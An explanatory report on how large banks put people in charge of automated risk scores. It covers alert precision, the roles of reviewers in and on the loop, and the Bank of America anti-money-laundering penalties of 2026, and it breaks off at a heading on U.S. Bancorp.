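# Human oversight of automated risk assessment in large banks

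## How banks score risk and turn scores into work for people

In automated risk assessment, a bank uses software to estimate how likely a payment, customer, loan or trade is to cause harm through crime, a breach of sanctions or a financial loss. The estimate is a number called a risk score. When the score reaches a threshold the bank has set, the software may raise an alert, which is a notice that something may need examination, or it may block a payment or refuse a loan. Human oversight means that people examine alerts, overrule individual decisions, choose thresholds, test models and sometimes switch a system off. Large banks score nearly everything that passes through them, and their staff look at a small share of the results.

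### Five kinds of risk assessment

Banks usually run separate systems for five kinds of risk, and different departments deal with the output.

| Kind | Object of the score | Typical speed | What a high score triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-laundering monitoring | Activity on an account over days or months | Overnight or slower, after the payments have gone | An alert for an analyst, and possibly a report to the authorities |
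| Payment fraud | A single card purchase or transfer | A fraction of a second, before approval | Refusal, a hold, or a request that the customer confirm the payment |
| Sanctions screening | Likeness between names in a payment or customer file and names on government lists | Seconds, before the payment leaves; customer files again whenever a list changes | A stop on the payment until a person clears or confirms the match |
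| Credit risk | The chance that a borrower will fail to repay | Seconds for a credit card, weeks for a large company loan | Refusal, referral to a loan officer, a lower limit or a higher price |
| Trading risk | A single order, or the possible loss on a whole portfolio | Well under a second for an order; daily or several times a day for a portfolio | Rejection of the order, a warning to risk managers, a forced cut in the position, or a kill switch that halts the trading system and cancels its open orders |

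The numbers have different meanings in different rows. A sanctions score measures how alike two names are, so an innocent customer with a common name can score very high. On many credit scorecards, a high score indicates a safe borrower, and banks refuse applicants with low scores. Portfolio risk is often expressed as an amount of money. The most widely known measure, value at risk, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, one trading day in a hundred.

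The systems also differ in how soon a bank finds out that it was wrong. A fraud victim complains, and a borrower who cannot pay misses an instalment. Money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as legitimate income, produces no complaint, so the bank may never learn whether an account it reported or ignored belonged to a criminal.

### Rules, learned models, language models and agents

In a points-based system, staff list signs of risk and assign points to each, such as 25 for a sender who has never paid this customer before. The software adds up the points. Anyone can trace how a payment scored 85, but the rules stay the same until somebody edits them, even if criminals worked them out long ago. A credit scorecard looks similar, but statisticians usually estimate its points from the records of past borrowers.

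A machine-learning model takes its weights from data. Developers supply past payments or loans, each labelled with its outcome, and an algorithm searches for combinations of features that separate the bad from the good. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, at 32% of reported uses. The method builds many small decision trees in sequence, fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs into one score. Such a model can pick up combinations that no rule-writer thought of, but its scores are harder to explain, and 81% of the firms using AI in that survey applied some further method to estimate what drove a result. The labels are another weakness, because in money-laundering work they mostly record what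 earlier analysts concluded about cases that an earlier system had flagged.

Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and banks use them in risk work mainly to read and write. A model might summarise a customer's file, compare a news story with a customer's details, or draft the narrative part of a report. An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out several steps with software tools. To review an alert, it might fetch account records, search a company register and propose that an analyst close the alert. A single alert can involve all four technologies, with rules raising it, a machine-learning model ranking it, an agent collecting the file and a language model writing the summary.

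### One payment, from score to report

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the main anti-money-laundering law, governs how banks get from a risk score to a report. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the council where US bank supervisors agree on common standards, divides the work into five components: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, completing and filing the report, and monitoring continuing activity. It also advises examiners to pick an alert and follow it through the whole process.

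Suppose a bakery's account receives $48,000 from an unfamiliar company, and the bakery sends $46,000 of it abroad the next morning. Before the payment leaves, sanctions software compares the names in it with government lists and finds no close match. The fraud model gives it a low score because the owner is using her usual phone and password, and the payment goes through. That night, a points-based anti-money-laundering system checks the account. It gives 40 points for money that leaves within a day of arriving, 25 for the unfamiliar sender and 20 for the destination. The total of 85 is above the threshold of 70, so the system raises an alert.

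Triage determines who looks at the alert and how soon. An analyst then spends perhaps 20 minutes on it. Most alerts end there because the analyst finds an innocent explanation, such as an invoice showing that the bakery bought an oven. In this case, the analyst finds no oven purchase, two similar transfers in the previous month, and two earlier alerts that nobody had connected. She opens a case, which joins the three alerts into one investigation. An investigator with more time gathers records, looks into the company that sent the money, and asks the branch what it knows about the customer.

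The bank must now decide whether the law requires a report. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when transactions total $5,000 or more and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of several things, such as that the money comes from crime. It must generally file within 30 days of first detecting the facts. *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?* (Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda, 2021) explains that the decision belongs to the BSA officer, the manager responsible for compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, who must be able to act with authority and independence, even if the branch objects that it has known the baker for years.

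This separation follows a common scheme called the three lines of defence. The first line is the business units and operations staff who take risks and run the daily controls. The second is the risk and compliance departments, which set standards and challenge the first line's decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board.

The second line also influences the adoption of AI. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025, describes second-line functions as so cautious about AI that they may delay its introduction. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was good.

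The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that receives SARs, says in guidance that banks need not document a decision not to file one. But *New SAR guidance*, a commentary by the accounting firm Wipfli, points out that many enforcement actions have required banks to improve this documentation, and that the FFIEC instructs examiners to sample a bank's research decisions. A bank that stopped documenting these decisions would save its analysts some writing, but nobody could later check why they had not filed.

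Once filed, the report enters a database that investigators search. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) states that only 11.7% of the investigations opened that year by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, originated in a BSA filing. Yet 88.6% of the cases they opened had at least one filing associated with the main subject. These figures suggest that a report more often supports an existing inquiry than starts one, so counting the prosecutions that follow is a poor way for a bank to judge its alerts.

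### Why most alerts on rare crimes are false

A false positive is an alert on activity that proves harmless, and precision is the share of alerts that prove justified. Precision can be very low even when the system is good at telling illicit payments from ordinary ones, because illicit payments are so rare.

In another invented example, a bank handles 10 million payments a day, of which 100 are illicit. Its system flags 90% of the illicit payments and 0.1% of the others. That produces 90 true alerts and, from the 9,999,900 legitimate payments, about 10,000 false ones. Precision is 90 divided by 10,090, or about 0.9%. If an analyst needs 20 minutes for each alert, one day's alerts take about 3,360 hours, or about 480 analysts working seven productive hours each. Together they will find 90 illicit payments, fewer than one for every five analysts, and will not see the ten that the system failed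 to flag.

The general formula, with p for the share of payments that are illicit, d for the share of illicit payments that the system flags and f for the share of legitimate payments that it flags, is:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Detecting more illicit payments would barely improve precision, which would reach only 1% if the system caught all 100 and nothing else changed. Cutting false flags tenfold, to 0.01% of legitimate payments, would raise precision to 8.3% and reduce the staff needed to about 52. However, banks can't get this result just by raising the alert threshold, because that would normally remove some true alerts along with the false ones.

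Precision is low in the payments example mainly because the crime is so rare. With the same detection rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 97% in a loan book where 3 borrowers in 100 default (again an invented figure). Overall accuracy is almost useless here, because the system in the payments example classifies 99.9% of payments correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of them.

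In practice, one alert may cover dozens of payments, review times vary widely, and no bank knows how many illicit payments it carries. Banks therefore tend to count an alert as justified if it led to a suspicious activity report (SAR), which records a suspicion but is not proof of guilt.

### Payments, reports and the spread of AI

The invented bank is a plausible size. The Federal Reserve (2026) counted 236.6 billion noncash payments by US consumers and businesses in 2024, about 646 million a day, so the bank's 10 million would be about 1.5% of the national total. According to *Fed data show noncash payments grew, credit cards outpaced debit cards* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the number had grown by 31.9 billion since 2021, the largest three-year rise since the estimates began in 2000. If the bank's payments grew by the same proportion, nearly 16%, it would need about 75 analysts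 on top of its 480, assuming the same threshold and error rates.

Cards accounted for 79% of payments but 8% of the money, Orrick notes. Most of the money moved through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries American salaries and bill payments. The Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)* puts ACH's share of the value at 74% in 2024. Nacha, the network's governing body, reported in *Same Day ACH and Business-to-Business Payments Propel ACH Network Volume Growth* (2026) that traffic kept growing, to 35.2 billion payments in 2025. A bank that assigned reviewers by the number of payments would have them looking mainly at card purchases.

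Reports to the authorities are rising too. FinCEN counted 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the fiscal year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The FDIC's supervisory manual, *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), describes SARs and currency transaction reports as banks' primary means of meeting the act's requirements. Currency transaction reports are due on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anyone finds them suspicious, so it is the SARs that require judgement. Filers submitted 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the same year.

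Banks file only about half of those reports. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), an accounting firm's reading of FinCEN data, attributes 2.193 million of the calendar year's 4.105 million SARs to banks, savings associations and credit unions. That total is well below FinCEN's fiscal-year figure, and the different dates alone are unlikely to explain the gap, since the two periods share nine months. The growth rate Forvis Mazars gives implies that these institutions filed about 2.04 million SARs in 2024, or one for every 116,000 noncash payments. The comparison is crude, because one SAR can cover many payments and some SARs concern cash, but it suggests that the rate assumed in the example above, one illicit payment in 100,000, is not absurd.

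The best regular source on the use of AI is a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 118 firms that responded to the 2024 edition, 75% used AI and 33% used it to detect fraud. Of all reported uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The median number of uses was 39 at large UK banks and 49 at large international banks, compared with nine across all respondents.

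The two authorities published a fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a trade-press report, says that 196 firms replied and 86% used AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024, and that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI, which includes language models, made up 56% of reported systems, and that the ten largest users among the respondents held 43% of all systems and 62% of those rated highly material. These figures don't measure automation as a whole, because a firm may well not count a points-based system as AI and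 could score every payment by machine without adding to the percentages.

The new edition also covered agents, in a longer questionnaire that 105 firms completed. DIGIT reports that 80% of these firms had deployed agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The 2024 figure was also 2%, but it was a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the two figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same.

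The 80% figure also needs careful interpretation. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* discusses a global survey in which about 21% of financial firms had moved past the pilot stage with agents. In the British survey, the most common types were tools for office productivity and writing code. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of British respondents expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

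## Where people intervene, and what they must be able to do

People oversee automated decisions in very different ways, and a survey that records only whether an AI agent needs human approval does not capture those differences. An analyst might release a held payment, a committee might set a threshold once a year, and an auditor might test a fraud model. These roles differ in when the person acts, what they control, and what power they have.

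### Three questions about any intervention

A person can act before an automated decision, by setting limits for the system; during it, while the outcome can still change; or after it has taken effect. Whether a review comes during or after the decision depends on whether the decision has taken effect, not on how quickly the reviewer acts. Baum and Laux (2026), who classify human roles in AI systems in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that people who review decisions in batches still act in time if the organisation releases nothing until the review ends. An analyst who opens an alert two seconds after an instant payment has settled is too late to stop it.

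A person overseeing automated risk assessment may control one case, a threshold, a model or the whole system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division into layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, those in the systemic layer retrain or redesign the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. People with wider control usually know less about each customer. A loan officer reads an applicant's file before changing that person's outcome, but a committee that sets a new threshold changes outcomes for thousands of people without reading their files.

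People who oversee an automated risk system may be able to advise, to override its output or to shut it down entirely. An adviser gives an opinion that somebody else is free to ignore. A person who can override replaces the system's output in a single case, while people in charge of a threshold or model can change the output for all later cases by adjusting that threshold or model. A bank can grant these powers separately, so a fraud analyst might release a hundred wrongly blocked payments in a morning but have no authority to switch off the model that blocked them.

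### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight usually use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and as on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can prevent or change the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. Suppose fraud software holds a payment. With an analyst in the loop, the payment leaves only when the analyst releases it. With an analyst on the loop, it leaves after 30 minutes unless the analyst stops it. The analyst, the screen and the evidence may be the same in both designs, but if nobody comes to work, the payment leaves only under the second.

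In terms of the three questions, a person in the loop acts during the decision, usually on one case, and can override the system. "On the loop" is much vaguer. Baum and Laux use it for watching a system live, reviewing its logs every week and setting its limits in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves it for people who monitor a system and step in on exceptions, and calls those who set objectives and review aggregate performance "over the loop". Baum and Laux's usage would therefore put a threshold committee on the loop, while that book's would put it over the loop. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes both in-the-loop and on-the-loop designs as ways to oversee a system in real time, though it proposes extending them to the system's whole life.

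The larger problem, which agreed definitions would not solve, is that neither phrase describes the quality of the review. A person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without thinking, is in the loop but oversees nothing. Legal tests also look beyond a person's presence. *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

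Baum and Laux reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, because someone whose approval the process requires may lack critical distance from it. That seems too strict for a bank, where the loan officer who must sign an application may be best placed to notice that it is wrong. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They allow one person to hold both roles and suggest adding an independent reviewer at a higher level, much as banks already do with their second and third lines of defence.

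### A cross-border payment

The table shows where people at a typical bank could affect a payment like the bakery's transfer of $46,000 abroad.

| Person | When, relative to the payment | What the person controls | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that approves thresholds | Before | Threshold | Change it for all later payments |
| Specialist who tests the fraud model | Before | Model | Advise, or refuse approval |
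| Sanctions analyst, if a name matches | During, with the payment on hold | One case | Override: release or reject the payment |
| Fraud analyst, if the score is high | During, if the bank holds the payment | One case | Override: release or reject the payment |
| Fraud manager who watches total volumes | During | Whole system | Stop the model and fall back on simpler rules |
| Money-laundering analyst | After, often the next day | One case | Close the alert or open a case |
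| BSA officer | After | One case | Decide whether to file a SAR |
| Internal auditor | After, perhaps by months | Threshold or model | Advise |

The bakery's payment matched no listed name and had a low fraud score, so nobody was in the loop when it left. The people with the most influence over it had chosen, perhaps months earlier, the scores at which the software holds a payment. The money-laundering analyst saw the payment too late to stop it but in time for the separate decision of whether to report it. The BSA officer is in the loop for that decision because the bank files no report without the officer's approval.

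Whether a process has a human in the loop therefore depends on the decision in question. Baum and Laux make the same point with a car that changes lanes only with the driver's approval, sets its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

### A consumer loan

Suppose a nurse applies for a $15,000 loan through her bank's app. A language model reads her payslips and enters her income in a form. A points-based credit scorecard uses the form to calculate a score. The software approves applicants who score 700 or more, refuses those below 600, and sends the rest to a loan officer.

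Before the bank used the scorecard, credit managers chose the two thresholds, and specialists tested the scorecard on past borrowers. During the decision, the loan officer can approve or refuse applications in the middle band, but nobody reviews those outside it, such as applications that score 750 or 550. Afterwards, staff who handle complaints can reverse a refusal, and analysts who compare defaults with scores can propose a new scorecard.

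Suppose the language model enters the nurse's fortnightly pay as her monthly pay, which cuts her recorded income by more than half. The scorecard works correctly but uses the wrong figure, giving her 560 instead of 680, so the software refuses her and the loan officer never sees the application. Even if she had scored 610 and her application had reached him, the file would have looked consistent unless he opened the payslips. A clerk comparing recorded incomes with payslips one step earlier would have been much more likely to find the error.

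The European Banking Authority writes common rules for banks in the European Union. In May 2026, its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said people should check the results when banks use AI to assess credit. She wanted these checks at numerous points in a long chain of AI processes, not only at the end. She also said more complex models need more human control, so that banks can explain the outcomes to regulators. Her comments appeared in *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times.

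Her colleague Alain Otaegui said that banks can already largely automate fraud detection and know-your-customer checks, which establish who a customer is, but must keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop". He made these remarks to a journalist, and they are not rules. It is also unclear whether he meant a person who can halt individual decisions or one who reads monthly figures.

Extra checkpoints can also weaken each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found a risk that having two designated overseers would diffuse responsibility. A bank that adds checks to its loan process should therefore specify which errors each reviewer must look for.

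### What a reviewer needs

A person can be placed at the right point in the process, with formal power to intervene, and still change nothing. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four requirements: the overseer must be able to affect the risk, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own attention and actions, and want to reduce the risk. To meet these requirements in a bank, an overseer needs five working conditions: information beyond the score, competence, time, authority, and freedom from penalty for disagreeing. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it works through the other requirements, but a bank has to recruit and train for it separately. The need for each condition is clearest in a review that lacks only that one.

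An analyst who sees nothing but a customer's name and a score of 85 can only accept the score or guess. This is true even if she has 15 years' experience, an hour to decide, the authority to close the alert or open a case, and no risk of blame for either choice. She needs evidence from outside the system, such as invoices or the branch's knowledge of the business. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether a reviewer could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. They add that long exposure to a predictive model can shape an analyst's intuitions, so even an experienced reviewer may be less independent than she seems.

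A new recruit might have the opposite problem. He has an exporter's complete file and enough time to read it, but he doesn't realise that an invoice prices scrap metal at ten times the market rate, which can be a way to disguise a money transfer as trade. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows people the system's errors before they have to catch them at work. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also proposes testing reviewers from time to time without the system's help.

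Without enough time, reviewers can make little use of the file or their expertise. The analyst needed about 20 minutes to connect the bakery's alert with earlier activity. With only 90 seconds, she would have read the summary and closed the alert. Some decisions need less time than others. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) compares confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which is quick, with judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

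A reviewer lacks authority if they see that the software has halved the nurse's income but can only add a comment to the refusal. The EDPS describes a similar weakness at Ofqual, the exams regulator that used a statistical formula to adjust school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the formula.

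Finally, a reviewer may have all of this and still expect trouble for disagreeing with the system. Suppose her manager counts the alerts she closes per hour and asks for a written explanation only when she rejects the system's recommendation. Agreeing is then always safer for her, even when the system is wrong. According to the EDPS, staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme, a data-matching program that issued welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the output. Many still processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

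Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave a bad output alone if overriding it means filing a report. Yet a bank needs records of overrides to see where its system fails, and the EDPS checklist calls for recording and analysing all of them. One solution would be to require a short reason for every decision, whether or not the reviewer agrees with the system, although this would leave less time for review.

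In practice, human reviews often fail to meet several of these conditions at once. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a points-based algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. The rules let advisers override it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

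Good reviewers do not make a bad system acceptable. The EDPS checklist advises against deploying any system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most money-laundering monitoring, because analysts dismiss nearly every alert. But a dismissed alert has usually done the customer no harm, so the advice makes more sense for systems that block payments or refuse loans by themselves.

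### Three hard cases

An analyst who clears 200 alerts in seven working hours has about two minutes for each. She is formally a reviewer, because she controls one case at a time and can close it or pass it on. Two minutes is plenty for a sanctions alert on a customer who shares a listed person's name but was born 40 years later. An alert like the bakery's requires about 20 minutes, so a decision she makes in two should not count as a review.

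The bank can't tell the difference from her accuracy, because at the 0.9% precision of the earlier example, she would be right about 99% of the time if she closed every alert unread. A better test is to plant invented alerts that plainly deserve investigation and count how many she escalates. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies where they harm nobody and do not disrupt the reviewers' work. It also recommends a maximum workload per shift.

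A committee that sets a threshold once a year and sees no cases has more influence than any analyst. If it raised the money-laundering threshold from 70 to 90, the bakery's score of 85 would produce no alert, and probably nobody would ever open the file. Baum and Laux accept limits set in advance as a form of human control only if the limits apply to a live system in a particular setting and people can inspect the results and revise the limits. The committee meets that standard if it sees the outcomes of past alerts and the results of below-threshold testing, and can convene early when something changes. If it sees only the number of alerts and staff costs, it cannot judge the threshold. In either case the committee oversees only the threshold, so the bank cannot claim the committee's decision as human review of any customer's case.

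The third case is a weekly check on alerts that software has closed as harmless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) classes such periodic review as on-the-loop oversight with a delay. Suppose the software closes 5,000 alerts a week and a reviewer examines a random 10%, the rate the EDPS checklist gives as an example. She can reopen any of those 500 alerts, and the bank can still report the customer. She can affect the other 4,500 only by getting the software corrected.

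If ten of the week's closures are wrong, her sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them, so finding no errors in one week is weak evidence that the software works. Over four such weeks, the chance of missing all 40 wrong closures falls to about 1.5%, provided she recognises a wrong closure when she sees one. Her check counts as oversight if she can have the software changed or stopped, although a fault may persist for weeks before she finds it. The check does not count as human review of the alerts outside her sample.

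## Thresholds, staffing and the cases nobody sees

A reviewer who samples closed alerts can reopen any that the software closed wrongly, but activity that scores below the threshold normally gets no second look. If a committee sets the threshold too high, the bank misses every report that a lower threshold would have produced, and an auditor has no analyst's notes that would expose the mistake, as there would be if an analyst had wrongly dismissed a single alert. The usual management figures won't reveal the mistake either, because a higher threshold normally brings fewer alerts, shorter queues and better precision.

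Setting the threshold is therefore arguably the most consequential human decision in money-laundering monitoring. Enforcement cases against Bank of America in 2026 and U.S. Bancorp in 2018 support that view, although the Bank of America case also involved failures that no change of threshold would have prevented.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), dated 13 October, covers the conduct of Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, from January 2018 to July 2025. The bank admitted to FinCEN's statement of facts and to willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act. In civil cases under this law, "willfully" includes reckless disregard and willful blindness, so FinCEN did not have to show that anyone at the bank meant to help criminals.

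The case centred on Event Processor, points-based transaction-monitoring software that the bank had built for itself. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026), two lawyers at the firm Lowenstein Sandler, say it is unclear whether the bank used AI at all, but describe its automated systems as following fixed rules that staff had programmed.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers, had explained the mechanism four months earlier in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026). The order concerned Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America that relied on the same software. Automated monitoring systems and employees' referrals fed alerts into Event Processor, which grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. At 20 points, a group became a case and went to an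 investigator. Below 20, it stayed open and could gain points from new alerts. Once an alert in an open group was 13 months old, it "retired" without investigation, and the more recent alerts formed a new group.

Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a legal commentary on the FinCEN order, reports that the 20-point threshold was "initially set by stakeholder judgment" and remained in place until December 2023. The bank's internal tests repeatedly showed that certain high-risk factors earned only one point. If the points were simply added together, a customer who triggered such a factor once a month would never have had more than about 13 points at a time, and could have continued for years without anyone opening a case.

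### What the bank's tests found

The bank had evidence of what it was missing because it regularly carried out below-threshold testing, in which staff examine a sample of items that scored too low for review. Legal 500 puts the SAR yield, the share of sampled items that would lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR), at 38% to 45% for groups just under 20 points.

The SEC found that some groups below the threshold, which the bank did not investigate, had higher estimated yields of suspicious activity reports (SARs) than groups at or above it, which the bank did investigate. The bank could therefore have found more suspicious activity with the same number of investigators, which weakens any defence based on limited staff. According to the SEC, internal analyses had shown by April 2020 that some low-scoring groups would produce SARs, but the bank left the threshold unchanged for more than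 three and a half years.

Two sources define another figure from the case differently. Crowley and Priamursky write that between 2019 and 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system captured. *Kara para aklamaya göz yumdular*, a Turkish press report in Ekonomist, applies the same percentages only to the activity that the bank did not send for investigation, and describes them as the share that went unreported. The percentages would then be missed-report rates, and the upper end is close to the yields that FinCEN found. In Crowley and Priamursky's version, they measure how much the bank left uninvestigated, whether or not it deserved a report.

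In 2021 the bank recalibrated Event Processor. Legal 500 reports that this produced a net decrease in risk weights, and that the bank framed it around "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. In a points-based system, cutting the weights has the same effect as raising the threshold. If a bank cuts every weight by a tenth, a group that would have scored 22 scores 19.8. It falls below the unchanged threshold of 20 and nobody sees it, although the customer has done nothing differently. A committee that approves thresholds therefore needs to approve weights as well.

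One test exposed gaps in the controls. According to Legal 500, the executive who led the bank's work on financial crime in 2023 responded by having a senior manager rerun it. The second test concluded that Event Processor was "working as intended". A bank can have good reasons to repeat a test, such as a coding error, but repeating only the tests it dislikes will bias the results. Suppose a test wrongly passes a faulty system 20% of the time. If the bank reruns every failed test once, and the errors are independent, the faulty system's chance of passing rises to 36%. Allowing a second rerun raises it to 49%.

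The bank lowered the threshold in December 2023. A one-time review of past activity then identified nearly 8,900 missed SARs covering nearly $4 billion. The missed reports equal only about 0.4% of the SARs that all US banks, savings associations and credit unions filed in 2025, but they averaged about $450,000 each. The $4 billion was suspicious activity, which IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) rightly distinguishes from proven crime.

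Bank of America projected that the new settings would require about 16,000 additional investigations a month and 750 additional employees (UA.News, *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion*, 2026). That is about one investigation per additional employee per working day. Legal 500 reports that the bank expected its investigation volume to double, so it must have been carrying out about 16,000 a month before the change.

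FinCEN concluded that management had focused on resourcing instead of fixing the system, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. A rough calculation gives a similar amount. At $100,000 each per year (an invented figure), the 750 employees would have cost the bank $75 million a year, or $450 million over the six years from 2018 to 2023.

### Failures that a lower threshold would not have fixed

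A threshold affects only the activity that a system scores, and some of the bank's worst gaps involved activity that its system scored badly or not at all. Legal 500 reports that Event Processor gave only limited coverage to deposits of negotiable instruments, which include cheques and money orders, and that the bank did not distinguish money orders from other instruments. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car-auction customers received more than 680,000 money orders. FinCEN sorted these into roughly 220,000 suspicious groups worth more than $660 million in total. Many of the money orders were sequential and for round amounts that added up to just under $3,000, the level at which a buyer must show identification.

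Alerts about one of these customers did reach investigators, but they lacked the authority to act on what they found. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing the customer's accounts, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to understand where the customer's money came from. The team that managed the relationship objected, calling the customer "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a mitigation plan instead.

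Lowering the threshold did not stop all other suspicious transactions either. According to Legal 500, many transactions with signs of Chinese money-laundering networks went through after December 2023. In these schemes, customers who claimed to be in the electronics or logistics business paid off strangers' credit cards and wired money to China "for goods".

Crowley and Priamursky describe two other ways staff decisions kept activity out of sight. The bank's system automatically released a payment if its alert matched criteria that an analyst had cleared as a false positive, so one analyst's mistake could become a permanent rule. The bank also gave certain exempt customers zero points for risk factors connected with cash machines and structuring (splitting transactions to avoid a reporting requirement), so no threshold above zero could catch them on those factors.

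For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. A bank can use this share as a rough measure of what its own monitoring misses, without any sampling. The measure overstates the problem, because the police may ask about someone whose account looks ordinary, but a share this high was a strong warning. Ekonomist reports that examiners also took a small sample from the bank's $102 billion credit card portfolio and found ten accounts with signs of money laundering through trade. When the bank reviewed the ten accounts at the examiners' request, it reported hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions on five of them.

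A more extreme gap in coverage led FinCEN to fine a US broker-dealer $125 million. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke reports that more than 50,000 foreign-currency wires, worth over $10 billion, had gone unmonitored. Those payments had no scores, so even a threshold of one point would not have flagged them.

### The penalties and the bank's response

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted on the same day as FinCEN. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), which reproduces the agency's announcement, describes a system that failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions. The OCC also found that the bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching investigators, and that its auditors had missed long-standing problems.

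The penalties overlap because FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million against its own $1.2 billion, leaving $450 million. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, reached a separate $11.6 million settlement over 475 apparent violations. Legal 500 attributes these to problems such as poorly calibrated alerts and late updates to the lists of sanctioned names, and notes that OFAC gave the bank no credit for cooperating or fixing the problems. The U.S. Treasury puts the total at more than $1.21 billion, its third-largest penalty ever. In June, Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay the SEC $7.5 million without admitting the findings. The SEC had brought two earlier cases against the firm for failing to file SARs.

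Bank of America responded that it takes its duties on financial crime seriously and accepts responsibility for meeting them (KSAT, *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine*, 2026). It added that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, assigned thousands of employees to the work, and was "far along" with the required repairs. The next day, the bank said it had also reshuffled staff to deal with the regulators' concerns (Azhar, Basil and Schroeder, *Bank of America says it has completed a lot of work*, 2026).

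The OCC's account of the bank's progress is much less favourable. In December 2024, the OCC had already issued an order citing unsafe or unsound practices in the bank's transaction monitoring, models, investigations and staffing (OCC, 2024). More than a year later, it found that the bank had completed few of the significant steps and was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity. The two accounts may refer to different months, and outsiders will soon be better able to judge them. NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty* reports that the bank must work with a third party to search past transactions for activity it missed, and undergo independent reviews of its monitoring.

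Regulators have also disagreed with the bank about motive. According to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*, the Treasury found that the bank had put revenue ahead of compliance resources. The recalibration and the rejected account closure fit that finding, but one would also expect them from managers who had inherited a threshold, had a fixed budget, and saw the costs of investigation every month but almost never saw the consequences of missed reports.

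### U.S. Bancorp's alert caps

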